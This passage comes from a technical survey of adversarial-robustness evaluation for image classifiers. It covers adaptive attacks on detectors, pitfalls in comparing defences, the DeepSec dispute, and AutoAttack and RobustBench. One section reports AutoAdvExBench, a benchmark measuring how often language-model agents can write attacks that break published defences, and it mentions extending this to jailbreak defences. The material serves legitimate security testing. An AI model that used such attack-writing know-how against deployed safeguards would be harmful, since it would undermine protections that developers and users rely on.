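The researchers saw that a successful example needs an ordinary lead as well as an ordinary response to noise. They picked a natural image from another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same logits:

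minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

Here z gives the logits, x′ is the altered image and xₜ is the natural image from the other class. This attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the altered images when it used one type of noise. With ten types it caught 10%, because it then needs looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many natural images. Averaging the new objective over the noise reduced detection to 0%, which is lower than the detector's false alarm rate on natural images.

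As with the dropout detector, the loss that worked didn't contain the detector's formula. The researchers used the formula to work out what an acceptable image looks like, then aimed directly for such an image. They expect the method to work less well on an adversarially trained classifier, whose logits are harder to copy. Another team independently published a very similar attack on the same detector, so finding it may not have required unusual insight.

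### Why adaptive results rank defences poorly

Adaptive attacks are useful for refuting a robustness claim but poor for comparing two defences. Each defence gets its own attack, often written by different people, and nothing ensures that the attacks are equally strong. If they aren't, the less robust model can appear more robust, as the first section showed.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* shows how much depends on the attacker's persistence. The designers of ensemble diversity, a defence from the previous section that trains several networks to disagree with each other, reported 48% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.01. The researchers lowered this figure one change at a time:

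| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Designers' version, 10 iterations | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different attack, starting from misclassified images | 5% |
| The same, repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

A team that ran out of time after the third row would have published 20%, and the defence would have ranked above any rival that a team with more time had reduced to 10%.

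Adapting an attack takes skill as well as patience. Another defence gives each class its own detector. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that looked sensible and left 30% accuracy, but their loss raised the scores of all the wrong-class detectors, when an attacker needs to fool only one. Targeting one wrong class at a time reduced accuracy to 11%. The researchers had at first expected this defence to survive.

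The attacks behind the final figures weren't equally thorough, because the researchers wanted to show that the original tests were inadequate, not to drive every accuracy to zero. They stopped at 43.9% on a defence that mixes each image with others, because more attempts would have taken a lot of computation and the same network scores 42.5% without the mixing. Ranking the thirteen defences by these figures would partly reflect how much work went into each attack.

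### Publishing the attack, and other replies

One reply is to publish every adaptive attack as code, as all three teams did. A later tester can then rerun the attack, look for mistakes and start from the strongest version. Rerunning it also requires the defence's code, which has become easier to get. In 2017, seven of the ten detectors had no released code, even after Carlini and Wagner contacted their designers. By 2020, code was available for all thirteen defences, at least on request.

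Published code makes a result repeatable without making results for different defences comparable. An attack designed for *The Odds are Odd* is of little use for testing a defence with no detector, and it can even mislead designers who treat it as a template. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* warns against this with the informal rule that, for any attack, somebody can build a non-robust defence that stops it. Testing a defence against earlier adaptive attacks is therefore only a sanity check.

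Athalye and colleagues suggest combining attacks image by image and counting only the images on which every attack fails. A tester can do the same with two ports of the attack code. This makes the result depend less on any single attacker, and it works best when several people have published attacks on the same defence.

The 2020 researchers also sent their results to the designers of each defence. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied, and all confirmed the findings. Asking the designers helps check whether an attack respected the threat model, but it can't show whether a stronger attack exists.

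### Asking language models to write the attack

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argues that no automated tool can fully adapt itself to every defence. Such a tool would let testers give each defence the same amount of effort. AutoAttack, the best automated suite at the time, had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded where the hand-written attacks succeeded completely. It couldn't be applied directly to many of the others, such as detectors.

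Two of the same researchers later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents (models that can run code and edit files) can break published defences. The agent receives the defence's paper and code, a working version of the defended model, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. It must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. An attack counts as successful if it cuts the defended model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

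The search for defences started from 612,495 research papers and narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours of work. The final set has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 exercises from a Google self-study course. The exercises are real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built a specialised agent that runs the model, makes it differentiable, tries the fast gradient sign method, and extends this to projected gradient descent. The table shows the number of real defences, out of 51, on which each language model completed each of these four stages.

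| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Get a usable gradient | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Iterative attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most real defences, 11 of 51 (about 21%), and 13 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises, 18, but only six of the real defences (one passage in the paper gives nine). Results on the exercises' tidy teaching code therefore did not predict results on real research code well.

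Many attempts failed before the agent began adapting the attack, because it couldn't get the defence's code to work in the required form. When the gradients were obfuscated, the agent never found the right remedy. In one case it replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the image's pixels, which gave no useful direction. Giving the agent a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence didn't help much.

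No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A ranking based on these attacks would have made the defences with the oldest code look the most robust. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so cost was not the obstacle.

The highest achievable score may be below 51. If a model has 85% accuracy on clean images and a true robust accuracy of 47%, even the best possible attack can't push it below half its clean accuracy, so the attack would count as a failure. The scores come from language models available in early 2025. Such models have become much better at programming since then, so the scores are not a limit on what agents can do in 2026.

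Carlini and colleagues suggested extending the benchmark to defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce something its developer tried to prevent. They considered research on these defences young compared with the decade of work on images. The case for adaptive tests also applies to jailbreak defences, because a defence can stop every prompt on a fixed list and still fail against one written with that defence in mind.

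## Comparing the published results of two defences

Someone choosing between two defences often has to compare results from two papers, neither of which tests the other's model. Suppose one reports a robust accuracy of 55% and the other 48%. The higher figure indicates a more robust model only if both papers measured the same thing and both attacks came about equally close to finding the smallest perturbation that would fool the model.

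### Checking that the figures answer the same question

A reader can start by filling in this table for both papers.

| Condition | What may differ |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Attacks run directly on the defended model, or examples transferred from another model |
| Perturbation | Distance, budget and pixel range |
| Data | Dataset, image size and choice of images |
| Goal | Any wrong label, a random target, or the easiest or hardest target |
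| Images misclassified before the attack | Counted as successes, counted at zero distance, or left out |
| Attack | Code version, loss, iterations, restarts and any changes made for the defence |

The results of two defences usually can't be compared if they use different distance measures. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by 8/255, which gives an L2 distance of 1.74. That exceeds an L2 budget of 0.5, but changing a single value by 0.5 is within the L2 budget and exceeds the L-infinity one. Because each budget allows images that the other excludes, a model's robust accuracy can be higher under either one.

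The same distance can be defined in different ways. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel as one change under L0, however many of its three channels change. The saliency-map attack counts each changed channel separately, so the same altered image can have an L0 distance three times as large.

The choice of target label matters just as much. In the 2016 comparison of objectives on MNIST, the logit-difference attack needed a mean L2 distance of 1.94 for the easiest wrong label, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. A mean distance of 3.5, reported without the choice of target, could therefore come from a fragile model attacked towards random labels or a more robust one attacked towards the easiest.

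The way a paper counts images that the model already misclassifies can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has 80% clean accuracy and a mean distance of 0.50 on the images it classifies correctly, while model B has 95% and 0.45. A is ahead on those images. Including every misclassified image at zero distance changes the means to 0.40 for A and 0.43 for B, which puts B ahead. Both rankings are correct, but the second also reflects clean accuracy.

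Two defences tested with the same well-run attack at different perturbation budgets can still be ranked if the one with the higher score was tested at the larger budget. If A scores 60% at 8/255 and B scores 50% at 4/255, A would score at least 60% at 4/255 and B at most 50% at 8/255, so A leads at both budgets. If A had scored 50% at 8/255 and B 60% at 4/255, the results wouldn't establish a ranking.

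A defence's code can also change while its name stays the same. After Carlini broke SABRE, its designers added a component that their paper had not described. Changing one line of the new version then brought its accuracy below the baseline's. Readers therefore can't interpret a figure for "SABRE" without knowing which version of the code it refers to.

#### Using the same images for both models

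Suppose the same attack fails on 520 of 1,000 images against model A and on 490 of 1,000 against model B. If the two teams drew their images separately, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 22 images, so A's lead of 30 is weak evidence that it is more robust.

If both teams used the same images and published the result for each one, the reader can ignore the images on which the models agree. Suppose A alone withstands the attack on 50 images and B alone on 20. Chance would typically make these two counts differ by √70, or about 8, so a lead of 30 is strong evidence that A does better under this attack. The same totals would be weaker evidence without the per-image results, which is a good reason to publish them. However, per-image results can't correct for an attack that works badly on one of the models.

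### Averages that reward failure

The 2016 comparison of objectives also shows how averaging distances over only the successful attacks can mislead. With random targets, the difference of probabilities seems to beat the difference of logits only because its mean distance leaves out the instances on which it failed. Results for the other targets show the problem more clearly (success rates below 100% are in brackets).

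| Target label | Difference of probabilities | Difference of logits |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 4.55 (80%) | 1.94 |
| Random | 3.22 (44%) | 3.47 |
| Hardest | 2.93 (18%) | 6.03 |

As the task gets harder, the logit attack needs larger changes, as expected. But the mean change for the probability attack falls, because the attack succeeds on fewer and easier instances.

In a comparison of defences, the same error can make a defence look worse than it is. If the true distances for four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the attack finds only the two closest examples, the reported mean is 1.5 instead of 2.5. Another defence with the same true distances would get 3.5 if the attack found only the two farthest examples.

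Authors can avoid this by treating each failure as a distance larger than any the attack found, then reporting the median over all images. The probability attack would then have no median for random targets, because it failed on more than half of the instances. Any remaining error can only overstate a model's robustness.

Averaging success rates over several attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose three attacks succeed on 90%, 10% and 10% of the images for one model, and on 50% each for another. The averages are 37% and 50%, so the first model looks more robust, but an attacker who knows all three attacks would use the one that works 90% of the time. The average also depends on how many weak attacks are included. Adding six more attacks with 10% success would lower the first model's average from 37% to 19% without any change to the model.

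### Taking the worst result for each image

Reporting only the most successful attack is better than averaging, but it can still hide most of a model's errors. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, gives an example with two images and two attacks. Each attack fools the model on a different image, so reporting either one gives a robust accuracy of 50%. An attacker who tries both attacks on each image fools the model every time, so the true robust accuracy is zero.

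In what Goodfellow calls attack bundling, the tester runs every attack on each image, keeps the best result for that image, and then averages over all the images. The resulting success rate can be far higher than that of the best single attack. If 100 attacks each break a different one of 100 images, the best attack has a success rate of 1% and the bundle has 100%.

Bundling attacks, so that an image counts as broken if any of them succeeds, can also change which of two defences looks better. In this invented example, two attacks break the same 50 of 100 images on defence A, but on defence B each breaks a different 40. Defence B looks better against either attack alone, but worse against the bundle, which breaks 80 images on B and 50 on A.

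| Robust accuracy | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 alone | 50% | 60% |
| Attack 2 alone | 50% | 60% |
| Worse of the two figures | 50% | 60% |
| Worst result for each image | 50% | 20% |

The separate figures aren't enough to compute the last row, but they put bounds on it. When two attacks are run on the same images, the bundled accuracy is at most the lower of the two figures and at least their sum minus 100%. For defence B, it is between 20% and 60%.

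In practice, the gain from bundling attacks depends on how different they are. Goodfellow attacked a partly robust MNIST model at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, using projected gradient descent with 40 steps and with 1,000 steps. Bundling these two attacks with uniform noise was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step attack alone. Restarting each attack several times, which is also a form of bundling, helped more.

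Bundling assumes the attacker can try many attacks before committing to one. Goodfellow points out that an attacker may lack the time, or may face a service that bans accounts for suspicious queries. With white-box access, the attacker can avoid the ban by trying the attacks on a private copy first. If the defence is randomised, an image that fooled the model once may not do so again, so Goodfellow suggests choosing the image that works best on average over several calls.

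Comparing two defences requires running the same set of attacks on both. A model that faced ten attacks has had more chances to fail than one that faced two, so a careful author ends up with the lower robustness figure. The fairest comparison also adds an adaptive attack for each defence and reports the results with and without it. Every adversarial example must stay within the same perturbation budget. An example with an L2 distance of 0.4 doesn't count against an L-infinity claim if it changes one pixel by 0.3 and the claim only covers smaller changes.

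### Reading a whole curve instead of one point

Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks produce different headline figures. Cinà and colleagues note that neither a success rate at one budget nor a median distance shows how an attack performs at other budgets. The two figures can even rank a pair of defences in opposite orders, as they do for these distances on five images:

- Defence A: 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70
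- Defence B: 0.35, 0.38, 0.40, 0.42, 0.45

A looks better by the median, which is 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B. But at a budget of 0.30, B looks better because it classifies all five images correctly under attack, while A classifies only three. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget shows why the two comparisons favour different defences.

| Budget | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
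| 0.15 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.55 | 40% | 0% |

B withstands small changes on every image, but its images all fail at similar distances. A fails on two images after small changes and withstands larger changes on the other three. B is the better choice against an attacker limited to a distance of 0.30, but A is better against one who can go to 0.50. No single figure can therefore establish which defence is better, including the mean distance, which is 0.42 for A and 0.40 for B.

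When two curves cross, which defence leads depends on the budget. Authors should use the threat model to choose the budget before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that favours their own defence. When one curve lies above the other everywhere, the budget affects only the size of the lead.

A curve also lets the reader repeat one of the earlier sanity checks. If the curve levels off at 30% instead of reaching zero, the attack has failed on that 30% of the images.

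### The DeepSec dispute

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019), a large comparison presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, combined several of these errors. It released a platform with 16 attacks and 13 defences, all rewritten to work together, and used it to compare the defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A common platform should remove most of the mismatches in the first table, since every defence faces the same images and code.

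In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argued that readers should disregard DEEPSEC's main results, except as a study of how well adversarial examples transfer.

#### What the platform measured

Ling and colleagues made their adversarial examples on an undefended model, without using the defended models' gradients, and then tested the same images on each defended model. Carlini describes this as a transfer-only test, although the paper calls its setting "white-box".

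In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, an issue on the project's page, Carlini (2019) compares this to a computer that stores its bytes in an unusual order. No existing malware would run on it, but it would be no more secure, because an attacker could easily rewrite the malware.

Ling and colleagues replied that their paper had stated its assumption that the attacker knows the original model fully but doesn't know about the defence. They added that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove that a particular one is the best. This is true, and it makes adaptive results a poor way to rank defences. But running a standard attack directly on the defended model takes no special skill, and Carlini had asked for at least that. Ling and colleagues said their code could do this for most of the defences if the user replaced one model file.

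Carlini also objected that the paper's general statements omitted the assumption. He reported that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

#### Errors in the code

Carlini checked four of the attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. The success rates below for the gradient-sign methods and projected gradient descent are for an L-infinity budget of 0.3 on MNIST.

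| Attack | DeepSec | Other figure | Where the other figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's code on DeepSec's model |
| Saliency map | 76% | 95% | The CleverHans version |
| Iterative gradient sign | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| Projected gradient descent | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

The first row is the strongest evidence, since only the code differs. The last two rows are weaker evidence because the earlier work may have used more fragile models.

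The flawed defence was adversarial training with projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues had trained a large network on adversarial examples alone for 83 passes through the MNIST data. DeepSec trained a small network on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples for 20 passes. It ranked this version below a weaker form of adversarial training, contradicting earlier results.

Ling and colleagues admitted in the discussion of *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019) that they had carelessly mixed in the clean images, and they promised a fix. They thought the mistake was harmless because a clean image also lies within the allowed region. Mądry disagreed, citing experiments in which mixing made models less robust.

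They defended the small network, however, arguing that comparing defences with different architectures might be unfair. Mądry partly accepted this. He wrote that a fixed architecture and training time can be a valid basis for comparison, but only if someone tunes each defence's other settings to suit both. Settings chosen for a large network and long training may greatly weaken the defence on a small one. The two sides disagree partly about what the comparison should measure. A shared architecture tests what a training method adds to a given network, while a user choosing a model to deploy wants to know how good each method's best model is.

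#### Errors in the comparison

DeepSec scored each defence by its average result over all the attacks. By this measure NAT, a simpler form of adversarial training, ranked first on CIFAR-10, although earlier direct attacks had shown it to be less robust than Mądry and colleagues' method. The average also mixed threat models, with about 50% of its weight on L-infinity attacks, 45% on L2 and 5% on L0. The score therefore measured how a defence performed against an attacker who chooses a distance and then an attack at random.

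In *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (Carlini, 2019), Ling and colleagues answered that security is often relative in practice. They wrote that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP, although neither withstands every attack. Carlini agreed that security comes in degrees, but replied that accuracy under the worst attack already measures them. His example was the large gap between Mądry and colleagues' model and PixelDefend under strong attacks. Ling and colleagues were right that Mądry and colleagues' model is robust only within a stated budget. This is a reason to state the budget, but not to average over attacks.

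DeepSec also made the error of comparing success rates measured on different numbers of images. It tested two attacks on the adversarially trained model, a one-step attack that aims for the least likely label and an iterative version of it. The one-step attack seemed much stronger, with a success rate of 39% against 16.3% for the iterative one. But DeepSec tried only the examples that had already fooled the undefended model, and the one-step attack had produced just 134 of these from 1,000 images. The one-step attack therefore fooled the adversarially trained model on about 52 images, and the iterative attack fooled it on 163.

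Carlini also found that some of DeepSec's attack budgets were too large to be meaningful. The L-infinity budgets went up to 0.6, which is more than an attacker needs to turn any image grey. The attacker also succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2, so the results fail a basic sanity check. On CIFAR-10, the budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 were about three and six times the usual one. The adversarially trained model's designers claimed robustness only below 0.031, so a failure at 0.2 doesn't contradict their claim.

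Finally, the results had no error bars. Carlini ran DeepSec's fast gradient sign attack 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If two attacks vary this much, single runs of them would often differ by 10 points by chance, and only a gap of about 19 points or more would be convincing.

#### What changed afterwards

Carlini opened the issues in February 2019, and the critique followed in May. Carlini also presented it as a poster at the conference where the DeepSec paper appeared. The project's page now describes all the code as "re-constructed" to make it more readable and adaptable, but doesn't mention the promised correction to the training loss. According to ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* entry, the code was last changed on 21 May 2019, and 15 issues remained open years later. A DeepSec figure in a later paper is best treated as a result about transfer,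 obtained with code that may still contain these errors.

Carlini showed directly that the attack code was weak, but his claim that most of the defences have 0% robustness comes from earlier work. He also didn't check the other twelve defences or the other twelve attacks. His critique is therefore a good reason to reject DeepSec's ranking, but it doesn't provide a new one.

### What to report so that others can compare

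Another team can reproduce a robustness result, and compare it with their own, if the authors publish the following:

- **Threat model:** the distance, budget, pixel range and goal, and what the attacker knows about the defence, including any detector or source of randomness.
- **Data:** the dataset, the index of every image used, and all cropping, resizing and normalisation.
- **Model:** the trained parameters, the exact version of the code and the clean accuracy on the same images.
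- **Attack:** the library and its version, the loss, iterations, step size, restarts and stopping rule. For a Carlini-Wagner attack, this includes κ, the starting value of c and the number of search steps.
- **Success rule:** whether results are rounded to valid pixel values, how many draws a randomised model gets, and what counts as a failure for the defender if the model can reject images.
- **Results:** the outcome of every attack on every image, with distances for minimum-norm attacks, and the bundled accuracy as a curve.
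- **Checks:** separate runs at larger budgets and with more iterations, repeated runs to show random variation, and the adaptive attacks that the authors tried, including those that failed.

Most of this fits in one configuration file and one table with a row per image.

#### Applying the list to a 2026 defence

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), whose randomised defence appeared in the section on failed attacks, reports 76.63% accuracy under a gradient-based version of AutoAttack and 81.81% under Square Attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. If the dataset, distance and budget match, the randomised defence is ahead by 1.35 points, but several items on the list could remove that lead.

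The rule for counting an attack as successful matters most here because the defence is randomised, so the same altered images can give very different accuracies under different rules. Suppose an altered image fools the model in 70% of random draws. If the tester draws once, the attack will probably succeed. If the tester draws ten times, the attack has about a 3% chance of success when it must fool the model in all ten draws, but is almost certain to succeed when one is enough.

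The bundled accuracy also depends on which images each attack broke. If both attacks ran on the same images, it lies between 58.44% and 76.63%. Some images were probably misclassified before either attack and so count as errors in both figures, which would keep the bundled accuracy above the lower end. But if Square Attack broke only another 2% of the images, the defence would fall behind.

The number of steps raises a further doubt, because the defence's accuracy may still have been falling when the iterative attack stopped at 100.

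Chance could also explain the gap. With 1,000 separately chosen images for each model, two equally robust models would typically differ by about 1.9 points. With 10,000 images each, the typical difference would be 0.6 points, so sampling alone would be fairly unlikely to produce a lead of 1.35 points. The two published figures don't establish which defence is more robust. A tester would need to run both models on the same images with the same success rule to find out.

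## Standard attack suites and public leaderboards

Most of the mismatches between two papers disappear if a third party runs the same attacks on both models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers, does this with a suite of four attacks called AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced the suite, which is designed so that the tester has nothing to tune. Croce and Hein had seen researchers try to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines and still overestimate robustness, and they blamed the lack of a test that works without adjustment for each defence. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test, much as Carlini and Wagner presented their attacks in 2016.

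### AutoAttack's four attacks

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Projected gradient descent with an automatic step size | 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with the logit ratio | The same search with another loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | 900 iterations |
| FAB | A minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary between two labels as flat at each step, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | 900 iterations |
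| Square Attack | Random changes, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

The nine wrong labels are those with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong label. On ImageNet, the limit of nine reduces computation, because an untargeted FAB attack would need a gradient for each of the 1,000 classes at every iteration.

The tester supplies only the distance and the budget. Each attack runs on the images the earlier ones failed to break, so an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Testing such an image takes 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries, while the released Carlini-Wagner L2 code can use 90,000 iterations at its default settings.

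Croce and Hein chose attacks that fail for different reasons. Square Attack uses no gradients, so a defence that only masks gradients doesn't stop it.

#### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget, which is enough to cross the whole allowed region. It then reviews its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a review in either of two cases:

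- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size alone, and the best loss hasn't improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best image it has found. Each step also carries over a quarter of the previous movement as momentum.

In the earlier worked diagnosis, image A jumped back and forth because its step size equalled the budget. Only about half of such steps raise the loss, so Auto-PGD would have halved the step size at the first review. The review points scale with the length of the run, so a longer run spends more iterations exploring with large steps.

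Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary projected gradient descent on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, the best fixed-step attack reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. Auto-PGD reduced it further, to 49.46%, with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss and to 48.53% with their new ratio loss. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy several times as much as automating the step size.

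### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Adding the same number to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, doesn't change the predicted label. A loss that depends only on the label decision shouldn't change under either operation. The Carlini-Wagner margin, the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, stays the same under the addition but is scaled by the multiplication.

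Dividing the margin by another difference between logits removes the scale. The gap between the two highest logits won't work, because for a correctly classified image it equals the margin, so the ratio would always be 1 and have no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore use the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

ratio = ( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The attack maximises the published loss, which is the negative of this ratio. While the predicted label is correct, the ratio lies between 0 and 1, reaching 0 where the prediction changes.

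Suppose the correct class has a logit of 5 and two other classes have logits of 3 and 1. The table shows the effect of multiplying every logit by 100.

| Quantity | Logits 5, 3, 1 | Logits 500, 300, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner margin | 2 | 200 |
| Logit ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |
| Weight on the correct class's logit in the cross-entropy gradient | 0.13 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic |

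The last row is 1 minus the probability of the correct class. With the larger logits, the other classes' probabilities round to zero, as they did in distilled networks. Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with the ratio.

The table makes the ratio's advantage over the margin look larger than it is. Under L-infinity distance, each step uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't change the sign. Scale matters more in the Carlini-Wagner attack, where the constant c has to balance the loss against the distance.

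The two losses also move the image in different directions. The margin's gradient gives equal weight to lowering the highest logit and raising the second, and no weight to the third. At logits of 5, 3 and 1, the ratio's gradient gives full weight to raising the second logit and half weight to lowering each of the others. Lowering the third logit does not by itself help the attacker, but the weight on it shrinks to zero as the image approaches the boundary, where the two directions agree.

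On individual models, attacks using the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks using the ratio loss, and never more than 5 points lower. The two losses gave nearly the same results on models trained against L2 perturbations.

The ratio needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four. If the target had the third-highest logit, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the ratio would stay at 1 whatever the attack did. The targeted version avoids this by replacing the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth.

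### Attacking 49 published models again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The median drop was about 4 points, so most of the original evaluations overestimated robustness only moderately, though a minority were badly wrong.

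The exception was a model with 52.84% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original paper. The model's designers had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

Some small drops may have other causes. A few of the original figures covered only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models from released code. Neither is likely to explain a 30-point drop.

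The table shows robust accuracy for six of the CIFAR-10 models. The L-infinity budget was 8/255, or 0.031 for k-winners-take-all.

| Defence | Original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 62.5% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 60.1% | 66.6% | 59.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
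| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| A replacement for the softmax loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

Adversarial interpolation training had the highest published robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, but it scored below ordinary adversarial training once all four attacks were run. Under the cross-entropy attack alone, it would have scored 71.4% against 44.8%. The ratio attack was the most reliable of the four, always within 12 points of the best attack on the same model. The cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind the best, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59.

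On one MNIST model, AutoAttack left 93.96% robust accuracy, and a verification method had proved at least 93.32%, so no attack could lower AutoAttack's figure by more than 0.64 points. The model's designers had trained it to be easy to verify, so this doesn't show that AutoAttack comes as close to the true robust accuracy on other models.

Croce and Hein also tested six randomised models, three of them at two budgets. They averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness can restore the correct label. All nine results were below the published ones, seven by more than 10 points.

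### RobustBench's rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this kind of test into a continuing leaderboard. It assumes a white-box attacker and ranks models on CIFAR-10, its 100-class version CIFAR-100, and ImageNet. Separate tables cover common corruptions such as fog and blur. These tables show average accuracy instead of worst-case accuracy because no attacker chooses the corruptions.

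A new entry needs a public paper and the trained model, which its designers may share privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a model based on its designers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it later. They also offer many of the models for download through a library called the Model Zoo, which lets a tester load one with two lines of code.

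The leaderboard excludes three types of defence:

- **Models whose gradients are generally zero**, such as those that round their inputs. Gradient attacks don't work on them, and a smooth stand-in has to be designed for each case.
- **Randomised models.** Averaging gradients isn't always enough to attack them, and one image can get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
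- **Models that run an optimisation loop on each image before classifying it.** Computing a gradient through the loop is very difficult or expensive, and testers usually have to write special losses.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The guide in RobustBench's website repository exempts defences with provable guarantees from this criticism.

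The ranking takes adaptive attacks into account. If anyone finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did, the leaderboard shows it in a column for the best known result. AutoAttack also applies the earlier sanity check on black-box attacks. It prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-winners-take-all, a model whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when they ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one.

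#### The leading models, and how current they are

Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* entry reproduces the project's list of downloadable models as of March 2025. The leaders under attack were:

| Dataset | Distance and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
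| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

In late 2020, the leading CIFAR-10 model in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* had 65.87% robust accuracy at the same L-infinity budget. The figure had risen about 8 points in a little over four years.

It is unclear whether anyone still updates the leaderboard in 2026. As of August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed the last change to the main code as 31 March 2025. The website has its own repository, so it could contain later entries. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* describes AutoAttack as its standard tool. But the best CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, from 2026, scores above the March 2025 leader's 75.28%. A claim to be "first on RobustBench" therefore needs a date and a comparison with recent papers.

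### Tuning a defence to the suite

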